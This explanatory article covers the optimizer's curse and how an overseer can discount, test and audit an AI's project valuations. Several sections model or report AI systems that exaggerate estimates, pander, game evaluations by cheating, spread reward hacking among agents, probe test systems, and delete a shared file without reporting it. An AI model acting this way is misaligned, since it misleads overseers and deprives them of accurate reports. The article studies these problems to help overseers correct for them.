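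Suppose the overseer keeps a share b of an estimate's distance from the prior mean. An extra dollar of exaggeration then raises the overseer's valuation by b dollars. If the cost of exaggerating rises with its square, the AI will exaggerate by b × γ, where γ reflects how easy this particular proposal is to inflate. The overseer can subtract the average exaggeration, but not the variation around it. If γ has a standard deviation of σ and is unrelated to the true value, the overseer's mean squared error is:

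τ² − 2bτ² + b²(τ² + s² + b²σ²)

An overseer who treats the amount of exaggeration as fixed will choose b = τ²/(τ² + s² + b²σ²). But the overseer's rule affects that amount, and accounting for this gives b = τ²/(τ² + s² + 2b²σ²), which is smaller. The table applies the rules to the running example with σ at $20 million, for a report that is $20 million after the overseer subtracts the average exaggeration.

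| Rule | Share kept (b) | Discounted estimate | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 0 | $2.0 million | $3.00 million |
| Basic formula | 0.36 | $8.5 million | $3.53 million |
| Take the exaggeration as given | 0.21 | $5.8 million | $2.67 million |
| Commit to a lower weight | 0.18 | $5.2 million | $2.64 million |

When the AI shapes proposals to score well, using the basic formula is worse than ignoring the AI. Most of the improvement comes from recognizing that the AI exaggerates, and committing to a lower weight adds only a little.

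The commitment is also hard to keep. Once the overseer has promised to give the AI's reports a weight of only 18%, the AI exaggerates less, and the best weight becomes 24%. The overseer will then see that $6.3 million is a better estimate for this project than $5.2 million. But if the AI expects the overseer to switch to 24%, it will go back to exaggerating more.

### Recommending the project that looks better

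An AI may distort its advice even when it and the overseer agree on which project is better. In *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), Che, Dessein and Kartik model an adviser who knows what each project is worth and wants the company to choose the best one, but ignores what the company could earn by rejecting them all. The overseer knows only how the values are distributed and can't check what the adviser says.

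Suppose the money would earn $10 million elsewhere. A warehouse is worth $7 million or $12 million, and a new product is worth $6 million or $20 million, with all four combinations equally likely. An honest AI recommends the warehouse only when the product is worth $6 million. The warehouses it recommends are worth $9.5 million on average, so the overseer would reject them. But if the AI expects this, it will always recommend the product, because it prefers a poor project to none.

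There is also a middle course, in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy. When the product is worth $6 million and the warehouse $7 million, the AI recommends the product a third of the time. This removes some of the weakest warehouses from its recommendations, which raises the average value of recommended warehouses to exactly $10 million. The overseer approves six out of seven of these warehouses. Recommended products are now worth $18 million on average instead of $20 million. The AI sometimes recommends the worse project because the overseer is more likely to approve it, which Che, Dessein and Kartik call pandering.

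If the overseer in this example promised to approve every recommendation, the AI would have no reason to pander, and the company's average return would rise from $14.67 million to $14.75 million. Such a promise is reasonable only because this AI ranks projects the same way the company does.

### Limiting which projects the AI may propose

In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2010), Armstrong and Vickers consider an agent whose preferences differ from its overseer's. The overseer can verify what a proposed project is worth, but doesn't know what other projects the agent found. The overseer can only influence the agent's choice by setting a rule in advance about which projects are allowed.

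Suppose large projects bring a net gain of $2 million and small ones $6 million, but the AI prefers large ones. Allowing large projects gains $2 million when the AI has found no small one, but loses $4 million when it has found one and passes it over. The overseer should therefore ban large projects if the chance that a small one is available is more than one in three, even though every large project is profitable. An AI that searches thousands of options will probably have found a small project too, so the overseer should be stricter when the AI searches more options.

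Shrinkage can't help here because the estimate contains no error. The company loses money because the AI doesn't mention the better project.

### Delegating to an AI of unknown alignment

The overseer may not know whether the AI shares the company's goals at all. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) model someone who must decide which patients to treat and can delegate the choice to an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. The decision maker knows the overall success rate in each group of patients, but only the AI knows how further information about patients relates to success. Fudenberg and Liang compare the best case, in which the AI is aligned and the unknown facts are favorable, with the worst case, in which the AI is misaligned and the facts are unfavorable.

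The same model can describe projects. Suppose 40 of 100 candidate projects would each gain $1 million and the other 60 would each lose $1 million. Without further information, the company should reject them all and earn nothing. An aligned AI with good enough data could pick out the 40 good projects, and the company would earn $40 million.

Checking the AI's report against the known success rate gives limited protection. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) explain that a misaligned AI could claim that two-thirds of the 60 bad projects would succeed and that all 40 good ones would fail. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the claim matches the known success rate. The company would approve all the bad projects and lose $60 million.

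The 2026 version describes two safeguards. The first fixes how many candidates the AI may select. With a quota of 40, the best case is still a gain of $40 million, but the worst case improves to a loss of $40 million. A quota of 15 reduces both figures to $15 million.

The second safeguard limits what the AI can learn. Suppose the overseer provides data that can prove a project will succeed, but can never show that its chance of success is below 20%. In the best case, the AI can now identify only 25 certain successes. But if it is misaligned, the worst projects it can find have a 20% chance of success and lose $0.6 million each on average. With a quota of 25, the company gains $25 million in the best case and loses $15 million in the worst. This is better than a quota of 15 with unrestricted data, which has the same worst case but gains only $15 million in the best case.

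Fudenberg and Liang prove that this asymmetry is optimal. When most candidates are bad, the overseer should never limit how strongly the data can indicate success, but may want to limit how strongly they can indicate failure. When most candidates are good, the reverse holds. They also find that a cautious overseer should rely on the AI only where the known success rate is close to 50%, because better information could help most there. The model doesn't determine how much weight to give the worst case.

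### What a top score means when models cheat

If an AI might cheat, the overseer can at least calculate how likely a very good result is to be genuine. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Its headline figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Suppose that cheating always earns the top score, and that honest work earns it 2% of the time. If the cheating rate is c, the probability that a top score came from cheating is:

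c / [c + 0.02 × (1 − c)]

The table also shows the result if honest work earns the top score 20% of the time. The last column uses the 2% rate again and treats a $20 million estimate as the top score. It assumes that a project with this estimate is worth $8.5 million if the work was honest and $2 million, the prior mean, if the AI cheated.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of a cheat, honest success 2% | Chance of a cheat, honest success 20% | Discounted estimate |
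|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 29% | 4% | $6.6 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 68% | 18% | $4.1 million |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% | 30% | $3.2 million |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 98% | 84% | $2.1 million |

How much the cheating rate matters depends on how often honest work reaches the top score. A rate of 4.1% is a modest problem if honest work often does, but if it rarely does, most top scores will come from cheating.

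### Why test rates may not carry over

An average cheating rate can hide large differences between scenarios. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has an average rate of 4%, but its rate in each scenario is either 0% or 100%. The overseer's projects may also be unlike any of the 25.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than the calculation assumes, because it includes cheating that wouldn't necessarily raise a project's estimated value. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that, when it had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report it.

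Investigators can also miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures reflect what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, NIST found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, according to Kouremetis, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. These studies used different denominators and probably different models and conditions, so the gap doesn't measure how much the earlier ones missed. But an overseer who treated any one figure as "the cheating rate" could be badly wrong.

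When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test system. UK AISI warns that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

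Cheating rates measured on agents working alone may be far too low for agents working in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If cheating always earns the top score and honest work earns it 2% of the time, a top score would come from cheating about half the time when 2% of agents cheat and 98% of the time when 44% do.

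Reports from ordinary use can't yet supply a better rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts, and an AI classifier labeled 6% of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and the site has no count of tasks that went well, so the 6% is a share of complaints, not of all tasks.

The overseer could instead audit a random sample of the AI's past proposals. The sample would match the company's own tasks and instructions, but ruling out a low rate of cheating takes a large sample. If a careful audit of 100 proposals finds no cheating, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, 61% of top-scoring proposals would be cheats if honest proposals got top scores 2% of the time.

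## Choosing whether to accept, reject or test

An overseer who has discounted the $20 million project to $8.5 million can carry it out, turn it down or pay for more evidence first. The discount is useful only if it changes that choice.

### When a discount changes the choice

If all the AI's estimates are equally reliable and share the same prior, discounting doesn't change their order. In the running example, estimates of $20 million, $15 million and $10 million become $8.5 million, $6.7 million and $4.9 million. A company that had to fund one of three equally expensive projects would pick the same one with or without the discount. If the company could also fund none of them, the discount could change its decision. At a cost of $9 million each, all three projects look profitable before the discount, and none does afterward.

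When projects have different costs, discounting can change their ranking because it lowers a project's value but not its cost. Suppose the project estimated at $20 million costs $9 million and the one estimated at $15 million costs $5 million. At face value, the first gains $11 million and the second gains $10 million. After discounting, the first loses $0.5 million and the second gains $1.7 million.

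Unequal reliability can reverse the ranking even when costs are the same. Suppose the AI values a second project at only $12 million, but an existing contract fixes most of the revenue, so s is $1 million instead of $4 million. The overseer keeps 90% of the estimate's distance from the prior mean, which gives a discounted estimate of $11 million, compared with $8.5 million for the first project. At that s, any AI estimate above $9.2 million would rank the second project above the first.

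In the simulation of 30 charitable programs mentioned near the start, the noisy programs had errors four times as large as the rest, and one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Shrinkage keeps 80% of a well-measured program's estimate but only 20% of a noisy one's, so a noisy program needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. After shrinkage, a well-measured program ranked first about 90% of the time. The choice between the leading program of each type was right about 75% of the time, up from 30%.

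The overseer therefore has to discount the estimated value of each proposal before choosing among them. If the AI shows only the proposal with the highest raw estimate, the overseer may discount that estimate correctly but miss another proposal that is worth more after discounting.

### Why the best correction depends on the aim

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish three aims that people often confuse. As before, c is the chosen option and b is the truly best one.

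- **Predicting what the chosen option will deliver.** The error is y_c − θ_c.
- **Comparing the chosen option's estimate with the truly best option.** The error is y_c − θ_b.
- **Avoiding a wrong choice.** The loss is θ_b − θ_c, which economists call regret.

Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives the third:

(y_c − θ_c) − (y_c − θ_b) = θ_b − θ_c

For example, suppose the company chooses a project estimated at $20 million but worth $14 million, while the best available project is worth $16 million. The estimate is $6 million above what the company will get and $4 million above the best it could have got, and the regret is $2 million. Once the company has chosen, lowering the estimate to $14 million makes it exact, but no correction can reduce the regret.

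Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two options and compared ways of correcting the winner's result. The table shows the methods they recommend for reducing average bias and regret. It gives the gap between the options in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

| Gap between the options | Predicting the winner's value | Comparing with the best option | Avoiding a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
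| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

Cross-fitting splits the data in half, picks the winner on one half and measures it on the other. It then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The bootstrap resamples the data many times to estimate how much selection inflates the winner's result, then subtracts that amount.

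Cross-fitting is worse at avoiding wrong choices because it picks each winner with only half the data. Suppose a company is choosing between two projects worth $16 million and $12 million, and each estimate has a standard error, s, of $4 million. If the company chooses the project with the higher estimate, its regret averages $0.96 million when it uses all the data and $1.23 million when it uses half.

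Berman and colleagues also ran a simulation based on Optimizely, a platform for A/B tests, in which 82% of the versions had no effect. Uncorrected results again gave the lowest regret. Shrinkage predicted values with the lowest mean squared error when there were few versions, and the bootstrap did better when there were many.

These simulations gave every option the same number of users, so the results were about equally reliable. Discounting equally reliable results doesn't change their order, so the advice to choose by uncorrected estimates doesn't carry over to an AI whose estimates vary in quality. Unlike shrinkage, cross-fitting and the bootstrap also need raw data to split or resample.

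### The rule for accepting a proposal

The company gains θ − c if it accepts a project, where c now stands for the cost, and nothing if it turns the project down. The overseer doesn't know θ, but the average of θ given the AI's estimate is the discounted estimate. The average gain from accepting is therefore the discounted estimate minus the cost, and the overseer should accept if this is positive.

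The cost should include what the same money and staff would earn the company if used elsewhere. The rule assumes that the company cares only about its average gain. If a single failure could bankrupt the company, it should require an extra margin.

In terms of the AI's original estimate, the rule is to accept if:

y > c + (s²/τ²)(c − m)

With a cost of $9 million, the threshold in the running example is 9 + (16/9) × 7, or $21.4 million, so the overseer should turn the project down. If s were $1 million, the threshold would be only $9.8 million. Hu and Tang derive the same threshold for changes that cost nothing to adopt but do harm on average.

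The threshold can also be lower than the cost. If comparable projects were worth $12 million on average, the overseer should accept any project estimated at more than $3.7 million, because projects with an estimate of $3.7 million would be worth $9 million on average.

Many organizations instead adopt a change only if its measured benefit is statistically significant. In the running example, a one-sided test at the 5% level would accept any estimate more than 1.645 standard errors above the cost, which means above $15.6 million. The $20 million project would pass. But the projects that pass are worth only $7.4 million on average, so the company would lose an average of about $1.6 million on each. Where most proposals are good, the same rule would reject too many.

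*Estimating the Value of Evidence-Based Decision Making* (Abadie, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much value is lost by using significance rules. The data are 4,857 experiments from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines and images for the same story. Choosing by significance at the 5% level gave 22% to 31% less value than choosing by discounted estimates, depending on the model of the true effects.

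### What a fresh test is worth

The project's discounted estimate is slightly below its $9 million cost. But its true value has a standard deviation of $2.4 million around that estimate, so there is a 41% chance that the project is worth more than it costs. A new test could show whether it is.

Suppose the company can run a pilot whose error has a standard deviation of $2 million. Its value follows from four steps:

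1. After the pilot, the overseer shrinks again, using $8.5 million as the prior mean and $2.4 million as τ. The discounted estimate moves 59% of the way toward the pilot's result.
2. The new discounted estimate will exceed the cost if the pilot's result is above $9.4 million.
3. Before the pilot, the overseer can already say how far the discounted estimate is likely to move. The standard deviation of the change is 2.4²/√(2.4² + 2²), or $1.84 million.
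4. There is therefore a 39% chance that the company will end up accepting the project. When it does, the project will be worth $10.3 million on average, a gain of $1.3 million.

A 39% chance of gaining $1.3 million is worth about $0.5 million, so the company should run the pilot if it costs less than that, including the cost of any delay.

Abadie and colleagues give a general formula for the value of evidence. If w is the standard deviation from the third step, and u is the gap between the discounted estimate and the cost, divided by w, a test is worth:

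w × [φ(u) − uΦ(−u)]

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The table applies the formula to other costs.

| Cost of the project | Decision without a test | Chance that the pilot changes it | Value of the pilot | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | Accept | 9% | $0.08 million | $0.19 million |
| $8 million | Accept | 40% | $0.52 million | $0.74 million |
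| $9 million | Reject | 39% | $0.50 million | $0.72 million |
| $10 million | Reject | 20% | $0.21 million | $0.38 million |
| $12 million | Reject | 3% | $0.02 million | $0.08 million |

A test is worth most when the discounted estimate equals the cost, because the result could then easily change the decision. Even a perfect test would be worth less than $0.1 million for a project that costs $12 million.

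These figures assume that the overseer would otherwise make the right decision. If the company would have approved the $9 million project by default, the pilot is worth about $1 million, because it also avoids the average loss of $0.5 million from that approval.

The test's errors must also be independent of the AI's. A second valuation from an unrelated source, with an s of $4 million, would be worth $0.28 million. A second valuation from the same AI would be worth only $0.12 million if half of its error variance came from assumptions that it makes every time. Hu and Tang's audit is a good model because it used 64 questions that the system had never used for selection.

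Looking for mistakes can be worth much more than a pilot if estimates may be badly wrong. If 5% of projects are exceptional and 5% of estimates are faulty, the overseer discounts the $20 million estimate to $11.5 million and would still accept the project, which costs $9 million. The check described earlier catches 90% of faults and raises no false alarms. It would stop the project about a third of the time, saving nearly $7 million each time, so it is worth about $2.3 million.

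A company that tests regularly may gain more from a wider range of ideas than from more precise tests, because it can reject the failures. Using a normal prior, Abadie and colleagues estimated that halving the error variance in Upworthy's experiments would have raised the experiments' value by 8%, while increasing the variance of the true effects by half would have raised it by 34%.

### Checking the discount against outcomes

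Once some projects have finished, the overseer can plot their outcomes against their discounted estimates and fit a straight line. If the discounts were right, the line should have a slope of 1 and pass through zero, because projects with a discounted estimate of $8 million, for example, would have been worth $8 million on average.

A slope below 1 means the discounted estimates are too spread out, usually because the overseer didn't shrink enough. In the basic model, the slope is the correct B divided by the B the overseer used. For example, an overseer who sets τ at 6 when it is really 3 uses a B of 0.69 instead of 0.36, which gives a slope of 0.52. The fitted line, in millions of dollars, is then 0.96 + 0.52 × the discounted estimate, which corrects that overseer's figure of $14.5 million to $8.5 million. A slope above 1 means the overseer shrank too much, perhaps by discounting twice.

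This check needs a long record. If luck after the decision has a standard deviation of $5 million, the slope from 20 projects has a standard error of about 0.7, so a slope of 0.5 would be weak evidence. With 100 projects, the standard error is about 0.3. Companies mainly carry out projects with high discounted estimates, and this narrow range makes the slope even less precise.

Seeing only accepted proposals can also make a correct discount look wrong. Suppose the company runs the $2 million-error pilot on every project, approves those whose updated estimate exceeds $9 million, and later compares outcomes with the discounted estimates from before the pilot. The approved projects would look like this:

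| Discounted estimate before the pilot | Average true value if approved |
|---|---|
| $6 million | $9.8 million |
| $8.5 million | $10.3 million |
| $12 million | $12.2 million |

A line through these points has a slope of about 0.4, even though every discount was right. Projects with a discounted estimate of $6 million needed an excellent pilot to win approval, so the few that were approved were much better than most projects with that estimate. An overseer who used the line to predict a project's value would expect $9.8 million from a new, untested project with the same estimate, but approving it would lose $3 million on average.

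The overseer can avoid this by recording the last discounted estimate before each decision, including the pilot's result, and comparing outcomes with that estimate. The slope then returns to 1, unless managers also relied on knowledge that the estimate didn't include.

Different kinds of projects are also worth checking separately. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 questions, shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement, but errors for individual combinations of model and task still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 percentage points.

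### Do people discount without being told to?

In several experiments, people barely discounted their estimates for the options they selected. *From Noise to Bias* (Feiler and Tong, 2022) reports five experiments in which people selected new products and forecast demand for them. People used their own noisy reading of the evidence directly as a forecast. This causes no bias when they consider products in isolation, but it can make them overestimate demand for the products they select. *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes a similar experiment by Feiler, Tong and Anastasia Ivantsova. People picked from a set of recently sold houses according to the likely sale price, and again tended to overestimate the ones they chose.

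Experience doesn't reliably fix the problem. Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, had people recommend either a risky project or a safe one in each of 100 rounds. Two computers also made recommendations, the company followed the majority, and participants learned how the risky project turned out only if the company carried it out. In one version, the computers had some information about the risky project, so the risky projects that the company carried out were better than average. Participants mostly relied on the success rate they saw and recommended the risky project too often.

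Participants could have avoided the mistake by counting only the rounds in which their own vote decided the outcome. Almost nobody ignored the other rounds completely, though the typical participant gave the deciding rounds four to five times as much weight. The extra weight helped little, because people cast the deciding vote in only about a third of rounds.

People also differ a great deal in how much they correct for information they can't see. Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that some participants corrected fully, while many ignored the missing information completely. A group's average correction may therefore describe almost nobody in it.

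Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found that people in an investment game strongly neglected selection when learning from others' results. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because sophisticated investors avoid more bad projects, which makes the visible results look better. If so, a company that screens the AI's proposals well may be especially likely to overrate the next one.

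Better presentation might help. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bid for a company whose value only the seller knows. The company is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, but the seller accepts only bids above its own valuation, so a successful bid suggests the company is one of the less valuable ones. In one version, from 1994, the best bid was 3.00, and a buyer who ignored what a successful bid implies would have bid 3.56. Actual bids were even higher. In another version, ignoring this implication leads buyers to bid too little, and people did bid too little. This suggests the cause was a failure to think about selection, not simply optimism.

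When experimenters turned a simple version of the game into an explicit choice among lotteries, the overbidding largely disappeared. An overseer could try something similar by having the AI report how projects like this one usually turn out. In the running example, the AI could report that about 41 of every 100 projects with a $20 million estimate are worth more than their $9 million cost, and that accepting all 100 would lose about $52 million. None of these experiments tested such a report, so a company that uses one should check whether it changes what its managers approve.

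## Evidence from project selection

Chosen projects often return less than estimated, but most organizations can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from selection because they have neither data on rejected projects nor results from fresh tests. The best evidence about AI proposals comes from a study that scored the same ideas before and after people carried them out.

### AI research ideas before and after testing

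Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from their preferred topics. An AI had written 24 of the ideas and human experts had written the other 19. Most of the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent about 100 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the method.

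Expert reviewers then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written the ideas. Reviewers from a similar group had scored the same ideas before anyone tested them.

| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
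| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, by margins that are unlikely to be due to chance. The AI ideas started well ahead and finished slightly behind, although the final difference is small enough to be due to chance when each idea counts once.

The early scores were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after testing was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. The correlation for excitement scores was −0.32 for the AI ideas, so the ones reviewers had found most exciting tended to do worse.

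If scores are equally spread out before and after testing, the correlation equals the slope of the regression line. With a correlation of 0.17, an AI idea would then be expected to keep only 17% of its lead over the average AI idea. But 24 ideas are too few for a precise estimate, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.54.

The human ideas show that estimates can be right on average and still be a poor basis for choosing. Their average effectiveness score barely changed between the early and final ratings, so reviewers had not overrated them as a group. But early scores were hardly related to final ones, so someone who had funded only the highest-rated human ideas would probably have been disappointed.

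### Selection or overrating

For the AI ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 candidates on each of seven topics. Removing near-duplicates left about 5%, or roughly 200 per topic. The same model then ranked these by comparing them in pairs over five rounds. The human experts submitted one idea each.

The optimizer's curse inflates the score used for choosing, which here was the model's ranking. The human reviewers scored the ideas afterward, so selection would have inflated their scores only if they tended to make the same mistakes as the model, for example by also overrating proposals that sound original. If their mistakes were independent of the model's, selection can't explain the drop.

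Alternatively, reviewers may overrate AI ideas in general, including those no one would have picked. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody randomly chose some of the lower-ranked ideas and carried them out. If their ratings had fallen as much as those of the top-ranked ideas, selection would not explain the drop.

The reviewers' comments suggest what went wrong. Before the experiments, they often assumed that the method would work. Afterward, they also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and results that might not generalize. The researchers used automatic scoring in place of the human evaluations proposed in six of the AI ideas, but leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

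Other work suggests that a written idea can be persuasive without being good. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge who read only the text preferred the rewrite. *HindSight* (2026) checked AI-generated ideas against later research and found that the ideas an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to match it (a correlation of −0.29). Matching later research is an imperfect test, since an original idea might match nothing for years. Still, if the judges all favor ideas that sound new, asking another judge won't help the overseer much.

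### How quickly a discount goes out of date

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and newer models are far better at some parts of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same limits and coding agent.

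The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This probably understates the model's efficiency a little, because the best of several expert attempts is partly due to luck, while the model's figure averages six attempts per task. GPT-4o, which came out a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was only 0.06 times as efficient as the experts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

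At that pace, a discount based on an older model's record can go out of date within months. But the 2.3 isn't evidence that the newer model's proposals turn out to be as valuable as estimated. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't measure whether a model can pick one worth solving. It also lets the model learn from each experiment, whereas the reviewers in the earlier study had to judge untested ideas. Opus 5.5's final results were only 1.14 times as good as the best expert's, a much smaller lead than its efficiency suggests.

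Recent models also still have some habits that produce overestimates. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated an experiment, so it had less chance of noticing that an apparent improvement was noise.

*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) still found that AI research proposals rated 11 points below human papers overall. The gap in execution was 8 points for AI proposals that resembled existing human work and 15 for those that didn't. An overseer should probably be more careful with an AI's unfamiliar ideas, for which comparable projects are also hardest to find.

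An AI can test its ideas before recommending them. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that runs AI ideas as experiments and uses the results to guide the next round. Within ten rounds, it found training methods that beat standard ones. Testing gives the overseer a measurement instead of a guess. But if the system used the same measurement to choose the winner, the winner's score will be too high, as happened when AI systems rewrote their own instructions.

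### Features that companies launch

Technology companies have unusually good records of how their chosen projects performed because they test most changes on randomly selected users. But if a company launches only the features with significantly positive results, the sum of their measured effects will overstate their true combined effect. Lee and Shen (2018) studied this problem at Airbnb in *Winner's Curse*.

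Suppose a feature has a true effect of θ, its test has a standard error of s, and the company launches it if the measured effect is above t. With normal errors, the feature adds this much to the overstatement on average:

s × φ((t − θ)/s)

As before, φ is the height of the standard normal curve. A feature that the company doesn't launch counts as zero. The expected overstatement in the total is the sum over every feature tested, including the failures. Nobody knows θ, so Lee and Shen use the measured effect in its place. The table shows what happens when t is 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance.

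| True effect | Chance of launch | Average overstatement if launched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.3 standard errors |
| 1 standard error | 17% | 1.5 standard errors |
| 2 standard errors | 52% | 0.8 standard errors |
| 3 standard errors | 85% | 0.3 standard errors |

The overstatement is worst for features that have no effect, and it hardly matters for features whose effects are large compared with the noise, such as the biggest gains at Bing.

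*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, points out that this can also send money to the wrong teams. Suppose two teams each test 100 features that do nothing. One team's tests have a standard error of $100,000 and the other's $400,000. On average, the first team will appear to have earned about $0.6 million and the second about $2.3 million. If the company sets budgets by these totals, it will give more money to the team with the noisier tests.

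The Amazon paper recommends shrinkage. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, gives similar advice in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*, a blog post prompted by Airbnb's work. A multilevel model applies shrinkage to all the tests at once and gives the company a corrected figure for each feature, which subtracting a total does not.

### Oil projects and acquisitions

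Oil companies can't use randomized experiments to choose which fields to develop, so they rely on estimates. *Systematic Prediction Errors in Oil and Gas Project and Portfolio Selection* (Begg and Bratvold, 2008) applies the selection argument to companies that rank possible projects by estimated value and fund the highest-ranked ones.

In the running example, if a company funds the top tenth of a long list of proposals, ten projects in all, their estimates will average $10.8 million but their true values will average only $5.2 million. The company would expect a total of about $108 million and get about $52 million, give or take $8 million, not counting luck after the decision. Spreading money over ten projects doesn't reduce this bias, but it makes the bias easier to see because the projects' individual surprises partly cancel out.

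That calculation assumes independent errors, but an oil company's estimates often share a forecast of oil prices. A wrong forecast can ruin the whole portfolio even if selection introduced no bias, so a decade's returns are weak evidence for or against an optimizer's curse.

In acquisitions, the target's stock market price provides a second estimate of its value. Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, considered the extreme case in which takeovers create no value and the market price is right. A company that values a target below its market price will not bid, so outsiders see only the valuations that were too high, and the premium that buyers pay is entirely error. Suppose a target is worth $100 million, and potential buyers' valuations are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of $20 million. Those who bid will value it at $116 million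 on average.

Real buyers may have good reasons to pay a premium, such as savings from combining two businesses, so Roll's argument may explain overpayment but doesn't measure it. *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2005) found that shareholders of acquiring US companies lost $240 billion around the announcements of acquisitions between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents per dollar spent. Without a small number of these deals, the shareholders would have gained. A 12% discount on every acquisition would therefore have been too large for most of them and far too small for the few with the largest losses.

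### Why public works cost more than planned

Public works have the best-known record of disappointing projects, and the longest dispute about the cause. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Actual costs exceeded estimates in almost nine out of ten projects. The average overrun was 28% for all projects and 45% for rail.

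They concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, or lying. They argued that honest mistakes should go in both directions and shrink as forecasters learn, but the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed forecasters who said that their superiors had pressed them to produce more favorable figures.

Psychologists offer another explanation, which is that planners think about how their own project should go and forget how similar projects went. This planning fallacy, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called it, would produce the same one-sided errors without any intent to deceive.

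*Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that selection can also produce the pattern, even if forecasters are honest and right on average. This weakens both of Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl's arguments against honest error. Selection produces errors in one direction among the projects that get built, and those errors will persist for 70 years unless the estimates become more precise.

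But selection can't explain overruns of every size. An average overrun of 45% means that estimates were roughly 31% below actual costs. Suppose, as the most favorable case for the selection theory, that all rail proposals really cost the same, estimates are unbiased, and a government builds the proposals with the lowest estimates. If it builds one proposal in four, the errors in the estimates need a standard deviation of about 24% of the true cost to produce that overrun, which is believable. If it builds half, the standard deviation must be about 39%. If it builds nine in ten, the standard deviation must be about 160%, which is not believable. Where governments turn down few proposals, most of the overrun must come from something else.

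As with the AI ideas, settling the question would take evidence about the rejected projects, such as independent cost estimates for a random sample of them.

### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, doesn't depend on settling the dispute. The forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out how far their actual costs exceeded the estimates, and raises the new estimate accordingly. The size of the increase depends on how much risk of an overrun the decision maker will accept.

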